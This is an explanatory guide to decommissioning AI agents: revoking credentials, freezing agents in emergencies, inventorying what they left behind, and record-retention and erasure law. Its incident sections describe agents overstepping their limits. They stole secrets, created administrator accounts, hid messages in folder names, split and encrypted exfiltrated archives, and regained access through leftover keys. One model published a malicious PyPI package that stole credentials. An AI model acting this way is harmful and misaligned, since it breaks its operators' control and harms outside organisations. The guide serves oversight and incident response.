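The first step needs a person with the authority to decide. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* distinguishes an agent's owners, who handle its technical administration, from its sponsors, who are accountable for its purpose and lifecycle decisions. *Control 2.26*, part of a governance framework for financial firms, requires a review or suspension of the agent when its sponsor leaves. Without such a rule, an agent can keep its permissions for years after the last person who understood it has left.

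In step 5, the shop should disable the agent's account but keep the account record, so that old log entries still point to a name. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Decommissioning and Retirement*, a blog post on coding agents, warns that removing an account's permissions is not enough, and that the identity provider, not just the agent's software, has to revoke any access it granted. The shop should also ask how long existing access tokens last, because a token issued before new ones were blocked may keep working until it expires.

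Steps 6 and 7 might produce a list like this one, which is as invented as the shop.

| What the shop finds | How it finds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Order changes from 200 days of refunds | The agent's account in the order system | Keeps them as business records |
| 14 reply templates in the help desk | The "created by" field | Has a supervisor check them and take them over |
| A help-desk rule that closes complaints from repeat customers after 30 days | The help desk's change log | Copies the rule, then switches it off |
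| A folder of customer photos that anyone with the link can open | A log of outgoing uploads | Moves the photos to restricted storage and closes the link |
| A second payment key, from a test in the first week | The payment provider's list of keys | Notes when somebody last used it, then revokes it |
| The agent's memory file | The harness | Keeps it in the snapshot; a person approves each entry that goes to the successor |

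The help-desk rule is the most worrying item. The help-desk software runs it without the agent's credentials, so step 5 did not stop it, and the rule could close complaints about the agent's own refunds.

Preserving an artifact before removing it takes a little longer, but the artifact may be the only evidence of how it got there. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, part of a software toolkit, says never to delete records during an active investigation or under a legal hold. For every other deletion, it says to note what was deleted, when, and by whom. That note helps a later reviewer distinguish a routine deletion from a suspicious gap in the records.

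For step 8, Vaughan recommends checks 7, 30 and 90 days after retirement, which here means days 207, 230 and 290. The shop looks for keys that still work, activity under the old agent's name, and charges from the model provider. Refused logins are also worth investigating because they suggest some program still has the old key. A job that runs once a year might not run before the last check, so somebody should also read through the lists of scheduled jobs.

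### Revoking first or copying first

The planned order leaves the agent's keys working until the snapshot is finished. That is fine if the shop is replacing the agent with a better one, but reckless if the agent has started paying strangers. At 1,000 requests a day and up to 200 euros each, the refund agent could cost the shop up to 200,000 euros a day, or about 8,300 euros an hour.

The July 2026 incident shows how much a running agent can do while people investigate. According to OpenAI's chronology, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stored the company's credentials, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. The responders were investigating rather than copying evidence, but a slow copy would have given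 the agents the same opportunity.

Cutting an agent off can destroy evidence if it also ends the agent's container. NHIMG, an industry group that runs courses on machine identities, warns about teams that isolate a container, wipe the machine and declare the incident contained before saving the record of the agent's run. NHIMG gives no figures, and it groups isolating a container, which leaves its memory and files intact, with wiping the machine, which destroys them.

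Most of the conflict disappears if the shop cuts off the agent's access without switching off the computer it runs on. In an emergency, this order makes sense:

1. Freeze the agent. The person on duty blocks its tool calls at the gateway, disables the payment key, and pauses its containers without ending them.
2. Copy what would otherwise disappear, such as working memory, temporary files and details of open sessions. Suspend all automatic deletion at the same time.
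3. Disable every other credential that the agent held, created or could read. Replace any signing key within its reach, because somebody with that key can make new credentials.
4. Warn outside organisations whose systems or credentials the agent may have used.
5. Take the full snapshot and make the inventory of artifacts.
6. Preserve the artifacts, remove them, and rebuild any machine that the agent controlled.
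7. Check that nothing still acts, then complete the record of the decision and close the registry entry.

Freezing the agent comes first because it limits the harm and stops the agent from deleting evidence. The paperwork can wait, although responders should write down the time of each action as they go. Responders notify outside organisations before taking the full inventory because those organisations may have to replace stolen passwords, and they can't do that until somebody tells them.

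Some systems don't let an operator pause a container. The operator then has to choose whether to cut off the agent's access or copy its state first. If the agent can spend money or reach other people's systems, the operator should cut off access first and accept losing some evidence. If the agent can only read internal documents and nobody suspects it of leaking them, taking a few minutes to copy its state first is probably worth the risk. The choice is much easier if the operator already sends logs to a separate machine, because cutting off access then loses only the last few unsaved steps.

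Somebody also has to decide that there is an emergency. On 27 June, three weeks before the July alert, the same monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

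### What the published guidance recommends

Cloud companies and government agencies have published advice on parts of this procedure. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* divides an agent's lifecycle into five stages, from development to decommissioned, and lists retirement steps for operators to automate. Kauffman and Jakubowski's *Automate incident response and forensics* describes a more general AWS procedure for investigating security incidents.

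The most official source is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American co-authors, announced it on 1 May. *Agent Decommissioning*, a January 2026 page from the framework for financial firms mentioned above, gives the most detailed steps but comes from a personal website and has no official standing.

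| Guidance | Planned retirement | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| AWS lifecycle guidance | Check dependencies; then remove resources, revoke permissions, update the registry and notify dependent systems | Revoke permissions and halt the agent immediately |
| Kauffman and Jakubowski | Covers incidents only | Contain, acquire evidence, examine it, analyse it |
| Microsoft | Revoke permissions or disable the template behind a group of agents | Microsoft also describes a block on new access tokens for all agent identities |
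| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No procedure; credentials should expire when the job is complete | Prepare and test a response plan in advance |
| *Agent Decommissioning* | Disable, export records, retain them, delete the agent later | Disable within an hour, and preserve all logs and evidence |
| Vaughan | Save memory and transcripts, list dependencies, revoke credentials, block new runs | No separate order |

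Neither the planned procedure nor the emergency switch in the AWS lifecycle guidance includes preserving evidence, which is a serious gap for anyone who may have to explain an agent's conduct later. A team that automated the planned procedure as written could delete the refund agent's memory file along with its other resources. AWS does cover evidence elsewhere, but Kauffman and Jakubowski put containment before acquiring evidence, while AWS's general incident response guide discusses forensic evidence before containment. The order of chapters need not be the order of work, so the two may not really disagree, but a team in a hurry could follow either order.

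Microsoft's token block is quick and leaves the identities in place, which suits an investigation. But in the setup Microsoft describes, it applies to every agent identity in the organisation, so a shop with one faulty agent out of ten would also stop the nine that work properly. Disabling only the faulty agent is better if the shop knows which one it is, and the block is a sensible last resort if nobody does.

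The six agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, don't set out a sequence of retirement steps, but following their advice would make retirement easier. They recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete logs. An organisation that had done all this would have fewer forgotten credentials to revoke on day 200 and could trust more of its records.

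*Agent Decommissioning* shows why planned and emergency retirements need separate procedures. For the highest-risk agents, a planned retirement requires 30 days' notice and approval from four officials. In an emergency, somebody must disable the agent within an hour, without the notice or approvals.

### How to find what an agent left behind

The easiest way to begin an inventory is to look up everything done with each credential the agent held, using the records of the corresponding service. One credential often leads to others. In an example from AWS, the clean-up after one exposed access key covers a newly created role, unauthorised servers, changed access policies, and possibly further keys made for other users. The investigator has to repeat the search for each new credential until a search finds nothing new.

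The starting list is often incomplete. AWS (2026) reports that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories that incident responders use. The AWS team handles customers' incidents, so the claim reflects experience, but the team gives no figure for how often this happens.

Searching for an agent's identifier can reveal artifacts that a search by credential misses, such as when the agent has had several keys. Microsoft's administration page shows the agent identities created from one template, along with logs of sign-ins and administrative changes. Microsoft also recommends consistent names, such as "Agent-HROnboardingBot", so that people recognise agents in logs. This works for accounts that staff create, but not for those an agent creates on its own initiative. On 26 June, agents used a stolen administrator token to create two accounts, one of them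 called minizfe78, on OpenAI's package service within 22 minutes.

The harness can also label the artifacts themselves with the run number. When a coding agent saves a change to a program as a commit, the harness can add a line with the number to the commit message. It can put the same number in a document's properties or a cloud server's label. Two years later, a search for "run 119,412" would find everything that still carries the label.

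These marks help investigators find the agent's work, but they are weak proof of who made it, because anyone can type a run number into a commit message. A mark is also lost when somebody copies the text into another file. The harness, not the agent, should add the marks, and it should also digitally sign important changes. Investigators shouldn't assume that a person wrote an unmarked file, especially if the agent had a way around the harness.

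Logs of outgoing traffic can reveal artifacts outside the organisation, such as files on a public storage service. The July agents made such artifacts harder to find by sending some requests through other companies' services, so a connection log could show only the intermediary. They also split a 16-megabyte archive into five encrypted parts before uploading it to a public dataset. Inside OpenAI, the agents wrote messages in folder names, which a search of file contents would have missed.

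The remaining method is to ask other organisations, and the request should list account names, network addresses, file hashes and times that they can search for. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. That question didn't reveal the connection between the two companies' incidents. Three days later, OpenAI asked about particular credentials that its responders had found. Hugging Face recognised two of them and said its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside storage account used by the agents.

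### Why shared credentials defeat attribution

All of these searches become harder when several agents use the same credential. By design, many workloads in OpenAI's research environment shared one login for the package service. The service's log could show that someone with this login had created a folder, but the login alone didn't identify the agent. Investigators then have to match times and message contents with hundreds of transcripts, some of them incomplete.

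Shared credentials also make people slower to cut off an agent's access. If the refund agent shares its payment key with a program that pays suppliers, disabling the key stops both. The person on duty may hesitate for an hour to avoid delaying supplier payments, and during that hour the agent keeps paying refunds.

The solution, which AWS recommends, is to give each agent its own identity and temporary credentials that cover only what it needs. This separates agents, but not necessarily the runs of one agent. The refund desk has 1,000 runs a day, and a payment provider may not be willing to issue a key for each. The shop can use one key for the agent and put the run number in the reference field of each payment. This is weaker than a separate key for each run, because anyone with the key can write a false run number, but it is enough to connect an ordinary payment to its transcript.

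Giving an agent its own identity doesn't help if it uses somebody else's. The July agents often used credentials that people had accidentally published, so the services would have recorded the agents' actions under those people's names. An account holder may need OpenAI's transcripts to show that an agent was responsible.

### The July clean-ups

OpenAI cleaned up after its agents twice, and the first clean-up failed despite being careful. After heavy use by agents made the package service unavailable late on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and small programs that let agents run commands on the service. On 5 July they took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, without the shared login for new workloads and with the known vulnerable routes blocked.

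Responders were right to preserve the storage before rebuilding. OpenAI's later chronology of the old service goes back to a file that an agent wrote on 20 April, and the chronology would presumably have been much harder to reconstruct if they had wiped the storage.

Yet agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and that afternoon they started a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't been aware of the old board or of how important the agents' communication was. The responders had treated the problem mainly as a compromised server and fixed the server. But the agents behind the new board had trained while the old one was available, and rebuilding a server doesn't change what a model has learned. The refund shop would make the same mistake on a small scale if it cleaned up the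 help desk and then gave entry 17 to the new agent.

The second clean-up was larger. After stopping the ExploitGym runs, responders began to preserve and then remove the files agents had stored in the outside account. In the first hours of 20 July they terminated the six pods, disabled the 311 repositories and removed the 22 administrator accounts. They also reinstalled machines they knew agents had compromised, and started rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage.

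Responders looked at the outside files before removing them, which helped the same day because the files contained credentials that Hugging Face recognised. If they had deleted everything in the account without looking, they would have lost one of the quickest ways to connect the two incidents.

The 22 accounts were probably less dangerous than the leftover key material that agents on a different model used to regain administrator access on 19 July. OpenAI points out that these agents could generate a new credential whenever they wanted one, so they didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the server. Besides deleting the accounts, responders therefore have to replace the old signing key and revoke the credentials made with it, or somebody can recreate the accounts within minutes.

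The new agents had a separate task and different training from those that left the material, so retiring the first model would not have prevented this. An artifact is available to whoever finds it next, including other agents, outside attackers and the retired agent's successor. A clean-up plan that covers only one agent's accounts will miss that risk.

The chronology also records that pods and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs, but it doesn't identify who deleted them. Agents can delete things they created, whether or not they mean to hide what they did. An inventory based only on what still exists during the investigation would miss these items, so it should also use the creation and deletion logs.

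### A package that ran on 15 systems

Some artifacts spread before anybody can remove them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had instructions to break into a fictional company. The company's setup guide for new employees included a step to install a software package that didn't exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model had been told that it had no internet access, and it mistook the real PyPI for part of the exercise.

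The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's automatic security systems removed it. In that hour it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model then used them to enter more of the company's systems.

Removing the package from PyPI stopped new downloads, but it didn't remove the copies on those 15 systems or make the stolen credentials safe again. The model had also opened an email account and a PyPI account, and the collection point held stolen data. A full inventory would include the packages, credentials, accounts and stolen data, and the owners of the 15 systems would each have to check what the package did there.

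Anthropic found this incident and two others only after it began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the activity, although the earliest incident dated from April. An operator therefore has to search its own transcripts, while they still exist, for anything the agent published or created elsewhere, rather than treat silence from outside organisations as evidence that the agent left nothing behind.

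### How often credentials outlive their agents

The survey figures on leftover credentials come from companies that sell products for managing credentials. Vaughan cites a 2026 Token Security report in which 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents and 19% were highly confident that they fully remove unused ones. Roval AI's *Agent decommissioning* cites a 2025 report from the identity company Okta, in which 10% of companies had well-developed strategies for managing machine identities from creation to removal.

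These numbers fit the impression that few organisations do this well, but they record what respondents think of their own procedures, not how many credentials are left over. A company may delete its keys without a formal process, or forget some despite having one. Roval AI claims that the other 90% of companies are accumulating dormant agents with live permissions, but the Okta figure doesn't support that. To measure leftover credentials, a researcher could take a list of retired agents, check every credential they had, and count how many still work.

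METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public AI models. A flaw in the control panel, which an AI had largely written, silently disabled the login check, and somebody stole the key. The damage was limited because the researcher had no access to sensitive data. The server was still in use, but an abandoned server with the same flaw would have been just as exposed, with fewer people watching it.

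On 10 July, one of the July agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that other people had left in a single public dataset, all with permission to write to their owners' accounts. The agents also obtained access tokens for OpenAI's package service that were valid for a year. A year-long token would have outlasted all three of Vaughan's checks, and a search for recent activity wouldn't reveal it until somebody used it. The shop should therefore ask each service for a list of all valid tokens, including any that show no activity.

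Shorter key lifetimes are the most reliable protection against forgetting to revoke a key. If the refund agent's payment key expired every 24 hours, a copy that nobody revoked on day 200 would stop working by day 201. But the harness would need permission to request a new key each day, and that permission doesn't expire on its own, so it belongs at the top of the list in step 5.

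## How long to keep the records and what must be erased

A payment key should expire as soon as possible, but the record of what it paid for has to last until somebody asks about it. Suppose the refund shop deletes every record 183 days (about six months) after writing it. The record of how entry 17 got into the memory file disappears on day 223 and the record of the 180-euro payment on day 303, so both are gone when the complaint arrives on day 320.

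The records are full of customers' names, addresses and complaints, and European law requires the shop to delete personal data it no longer needs. The shop therefore can't keep everything indefinitely, and has to choose how long to keep each kind of record and be able to defend that choice.

### When the clock starts

A retention rule sets how long to keep records and when that period starts. With the period fixed at 183 days, the starting point determines whether the shop can answer the complaint.

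| The 183 days start | Day-40 record deleted | Day-120 record deleted | Left on day 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the event happens | Day 223 | Day 303 | Neither |
| When the agent last uses the learned state involved | Day 383 | Day 383 | Both |
| When the shop retires the agent | Day 383 | Day 383 | Both |

The last two rows agree only because the harness merged entry 17 into entry 31 on day 160, and the agent used entry 31 until the end, on day 200. A rule that did not account for the merge would count from day 160 and delete both records on day 343, 23 days after the complaint.

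If the shop's next agent inherits entry 31, the retirement clock makes the shop delete the records of the entry's origin on day 383, while the new agent is still acting on the entry. The last-use clock doesn't start until the new agent stops using the entry too. It also lets the shop delete some records sooner. For example, the records behind an entry that the old agent dropped on day 60 can be deleted on day 243. But the last-use clock works only if the harness logs which entries each run read and which older entries each merged entry came from.

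Counting the retention period from the agent's retirement requires only a date, so it is the sensible fallback. Its main drawback is that if an agent is in service for six years, the shop would hold the first customers' conversations for six and a half. It also fails for an agent that the shop keeps updating and never formally retires, though the shop could treat each change of model or instructions as the retirement of the old configuration.

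None of these clocks would help with a complaint on day 400, so the length of the retention period matters too. A reasonable guide is to keep records for as long as a customer can bring a claim. In England, a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. In Germany, the usual limit is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the customer knew, or should have known, about it. A German shop could therefore face a claim over the day-120 payment nearly four years later, or even later if the customer had no way of knowing about the claim.

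Microsoft's sample policy sets retention periods of three years for audit logs, the agent's lifetime plus three years for its identity records, and only 90 days for snapshots of session state unless there is an investigation. If the shop classed its nightly snapshots as session state, it would delete snapshot 119 on day 209. On day 320 it could prove that the agent made the payment but couldn't replay the decision. A snapshot should be kept as long as the log entries that refer to it. The policy's legal references also need checking, since it cites Article 12(2) of the EU AI Act for a retention period that Article 12 doesn't contain.

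### Laws that require records

Few laws require anyone to keep an agent's transcripts, and none of the rules below requires keeping a copy of what the agent had learned. In the EU AI Act, a provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the largest AI models. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission covers broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or themselves.

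| Rule | Whom it covers | Applies from | Minimum period | Transcripts or learned state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None | Event logs, not necessarily full transcripts |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of those systems | Same dates | Ten years | Documentation only |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers | Same dates | Six months | Automatic logs under their control |
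| AI Act, Article 73(6) | Providers after a serious incident | 2 August 2026, with doubts explained below | None | Restricts changes to the system |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 | Five years for redacted text | Neither |
| RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2027 | Five years for redacted text | Neither |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Already in force | Three or six years | Business communications, so parts of transcripts |

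The AI Act's "high-risk" category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An ordinary refund agent isn't in that category, so the shop could delete its logs every night without breaking these articles.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help with spotting risks and substantial modifications, and with monitoring the system in use. The article lists specific fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A provider of another high-risk system could perhaps comply with a log that names each tool call but omits the exact input.

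Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, requires providers to keep these logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A deployer that rents a model must keep only the logs under its own control, so the model provider's copies may fall outside its duty. Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The natural reading is that they run from each log entry, the starting point that does not work for the refund shop.

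Article 18 sets a much longer period, ten years from the date the system goes on the market, but Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists only documents such as technical descriptions and declarations of conformity. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to identify the version of the system and of relevant software. An investigator in the ninth year could therefore identify the version in use but have no copy to run. The annex also requires test logs, so records of tests before release may outlast records of what the system did to people after it.

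The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed all of these duties. They apply from December 2027 to systems in the areas listed above, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It's unclear whether an agent rewriting its own memory counts as a significant design change, though it probably doesn't if the provider planned for the agent to keep a memory.

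The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly for the Commission, five years from an infringement to impose penalties. If the infringement is continuing, the five years start when it ends. The office could therefore be investigating in the fourth year without the deployer's logs from the first, because the deployer had lawfully deleted them after six months.

### The bar on altering a system

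Article 73(6) comes closest to protecting learned state. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it. The European Commission's *Article 73* prohibits the provider from altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. If the refund agent were high-risk and the incident serious enough, deleting entry 17 from the live agent to test the effect would be such a change. The provider could run the test on a copy instead.

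The protection is narrow because the article requires the provider to inform the authorities, but not to wait for permission or keep a snapshot. It is also unclear how far the wording covers an urgent repair, or a routine update that a different team installs during the investigation. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* reports that the Commission's proposed guidance gives more detail on the investigative duties, including this prohibition. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed that guidance as a draft after the Omnibus.

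The starting date is uncertain too. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027, so the bar may have little effect before then.

### What the American rules reach

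According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), most of California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These companies must publish a safety framework and reports on their models. If they redact trade secrets or security details, they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same five-year rule in New York. If a report summarises how an agent behaved in a test, this rule doesn't require the developer to keep the test transcripts.

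An earlier version of the RAISE Act, from December 2025, went further. It required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was in use plus five years, and to keep information about their tests, according to the National Law Review. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. The amended law sets a flat five years, so guides from the previous winter may give the old period. If the five years run from publication, a model in service for six years could still be in use after its unredacted protocol has been deleted.

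The broker-dealer rule is the most relevant American rule for everyday agents, although the SEC wrote it long before they existed. A firm must keep communications about its business for three years and certain ledgers for six. If its agent emails a client about a trade, the firm has to keep the email as it would an employee's. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. It's less clear whether the agent's reasoning trace counts as a communication, since the model didn't send it to anyone. The rule doesn't cover memory files or weights unless their contents form one of the records it lists.

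Since 2023, broker-dealers have been able to choose between write-once storage and a system that logs every change and deletion with the time and the person responsible. The second option makes it easier to correct or restrict a record without hiding the change.

### Duties to delete

Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation doesn't set a number of days. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include data the organisation needs to fulfil a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim.

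Suppose that on day 250 the customer whose remark led to entry 17 asks the shop to erase her data. The entry can stay because it identifies nobody, but the transcript of run 39,518 contains her name and order. Nobody has complained about the day-120 payment, which went to a different customer, so the shop would struggle to justify keeping the transcript under the exception for legal claims. Deleting it would remove the only explanation of how entry 17 arose, so the shop could first write a short note that the entry came from a customer's unverified statement on day 40 and that no manager approved it.

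A shop has a weak case for keeping all 200,000 conversations "in case of a dispute", because the exception covers only what a claim requires. It can make a better case from its past complaints. If 99% of them arrived within 14 months, the shop can defend keeping payment records for that long, but it would struggle to justify keeping conversations that never involved a payment. Brandy Wityak, an incident responder at the security company LevelBlue, says in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* that companies do better with regulators when they have written down the reasons for their decisions. The shop should write down its reason for each retention period.

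The GDPR can also help someone who wants records kept. Under Article 18, a person can ask an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if the person needs it for a legal claim. The customer in the refund dispute would have to ask before day 303, while the records still existed.

Deleting personal data from an agent's memory is easy if each entry has a number and a known source. Nightly snapshots make it harder, because a name that was in the memory file for 200 nights is in 200 copies. Personal data is also harder to find after entries are merged. If the harness combines one customer's medical reason for a return with a general rule about late returns, a search for her name may miss the combined entry. The best solution is to keep names and personal circumstances out of the agent's long-term memory.

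Personal data is harder still to erase from model weights. If the shop trained an adapter on its customers' conversations, it may not be able to remove one person by deleting particular numbers from the file. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Authorities can order a company to retrain or even erase a model it developed unlawfully.

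Retraining without the person's data removes its influence but produces a different model. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove that influence from an existing model, also change its behaviour, and it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. Either way, a later replay would not test the model that dealt with the customer. If the old adapter must be deleted, the shop should first run the important replays, if it is still allowed to use the data for this, and keep the results without personal details.

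### Orders to destroy a model

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos, the facial data, and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

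Such orders are meant to keep a company from profiting from data it had no right to use. If it had to delete only the photos, it could keep most of their commercial value in the model. But destroying the model also destroys the best evidence of how it treated people. Someone who believes that a face-recognition model wrongly identified them may no longer be able to test it.

A regulator could avoid some of this loss by allowing time for tests before the deletion, or by letting an independent custodian keep one encrypted copy that nobody may use commercially. The objection to keeping a copy is that the data of people who helped build the model would still not be effectively deleted. Testing the model and then destroying it seems better when it contains children's data, but the case for keeping a copy is much stronger when the model may have caused deaths.

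### The New York Times order

A court can also stop a company from deleting records. In *New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in a federal court in New York, the newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. They were concerned that users who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those from chats that users had asked it to erase, which OpenAI normally deleted within 30 days.

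The order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT and the standard API that businesses use to access OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI argued that the order violated its users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, and data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November Judge Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

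For about four and a half months, OpenAI kept millions of people's deleted conversations because of a legal dispute they weren't part of. A company that promises deletion within 30 days should mention that a court can delay it. The order might not have helped the refund shop. If the shop's agent had used OpenAI's ordinary interface in those months, OpenAI would have kept the transcripts for longer, but it said it stored the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

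A legal hold for an agent should name the systems it covers as well as the dispute. Losey points out in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that evidence of an agent's conduct may be spread across the model's environment, cloud services, outside platforms and the tools that responders used. He recommends preserving the work of any AI that helped reconstruct the events, because its conclusions may become evidence too. At the refund shop, a hold that covered the transcripts but not the snapshots would let the nightly clean-up delete the agent's memory. Microsoft's policy extends retention until one year after an investigation ends, which allows time to challenge the result.

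### Erasing part of a record

The shop has several ways to remove personal data without losing the whole record. Each one costs it some evidence.

Redaction replaces names, addresses and other details with blanks or codes. After redacting the day-120 transcript, the shop could still show the order of events, the amount and the memory entry. But a replay would no longer use the exact input, and the missing words might have caused the model to pay. Codes such as "customer A" preserve more of the meaning than blanks. But if the shop keeps the list that links codes to names, the result is still personal data under the GDPR.

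Redaction also breaks the hash of a tamper-evident record. To keep the chain intact, the harness can add a secret random value to each field, hash each field separately, and put only these hashes in the chain. The shop can later erase the customer's name but keep its hash, so the chain still verifies and a reviewer can see that a field is missing. The shop must also erase the name's random value, or somebody could use it to test guesses of the name against the hash.

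Write-once storage prevents the shop from deleting a file early, even when a customer has a right to erasure. If the shop encrypts each customer's records with a different key and keeps the keys elsewhere, it can destroy one key and make every copy of that customer's records unreadable, including backups. It can erase the address and keep the payment amount only if it encrypted them with different keys. The shop also needs a rule for which key to use when a transcript mentions two customers.

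Destroying a key works only if no copy of it survives and the encryption remains secure. Regulators may not regard it as full deletion. In 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority accepted that comparable methods come close to the effect of erasure, but said they don't strictly erase the data. A shop that can delete the file should do so, and use key destruction for copies it can't reach.

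Keeping only hashes preserves the least. If the customer still has an email from day 120, the shop can use a hash to confirm that the text matches what it received, but it can't use the hash to find out what the email said if nobody has the text. Likewise, the shop can't learn from 9be3, the manifest's hash for the memory file, that the file had an entry about photos. Keeping only hashes therefore works when another party reliably holds the original, as the payment provider does with its transaction log. It is a poor way to keep learned state, which usually exists nowhere else.

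### When the records are gone

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information for existing or foreseeable litigation, didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable or deciding the case against the party.

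Suppose the refund shop were American. If it deleted the day-120 record on schedule on day 303 and had no reason to expect a lawsuit, it would probably face no penalty. If the customer had threatened to sue on day 290 and the shop had forgotten to stop the automatic deletion, the judge could act. The payment provider could replace the evidence of the amount, but nobody could replace the memory file. The severe penalties would still require proof that the shop let the deletion run on purpose, not just through carelessness.

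Rule 37(e) gives companies a reason to write down a retention schedule and follow it, but much less reason to record anything in the first place, because it covers only information that existed and was lost. If a shop's harness never logged memory entries, there is no log to lose and the rule doesn't apply, but the customer is just as unable to explain the payment as if the log had been deleted.

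The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more pressure on companies that have no records. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they didn't use professionally. A family could claim if an agent erased their photo collection, but not over a disputed 180-euro refund, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

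A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This standard is much easier to meet than the American rule because the claimant doesn't have to show any intent to hide evidence.

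There is a gap, though. The duty covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, and a manufacturer can argue that a log it deleted two years ago is no longer at its disposal. Two other provisions may help the claimant:

- The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.
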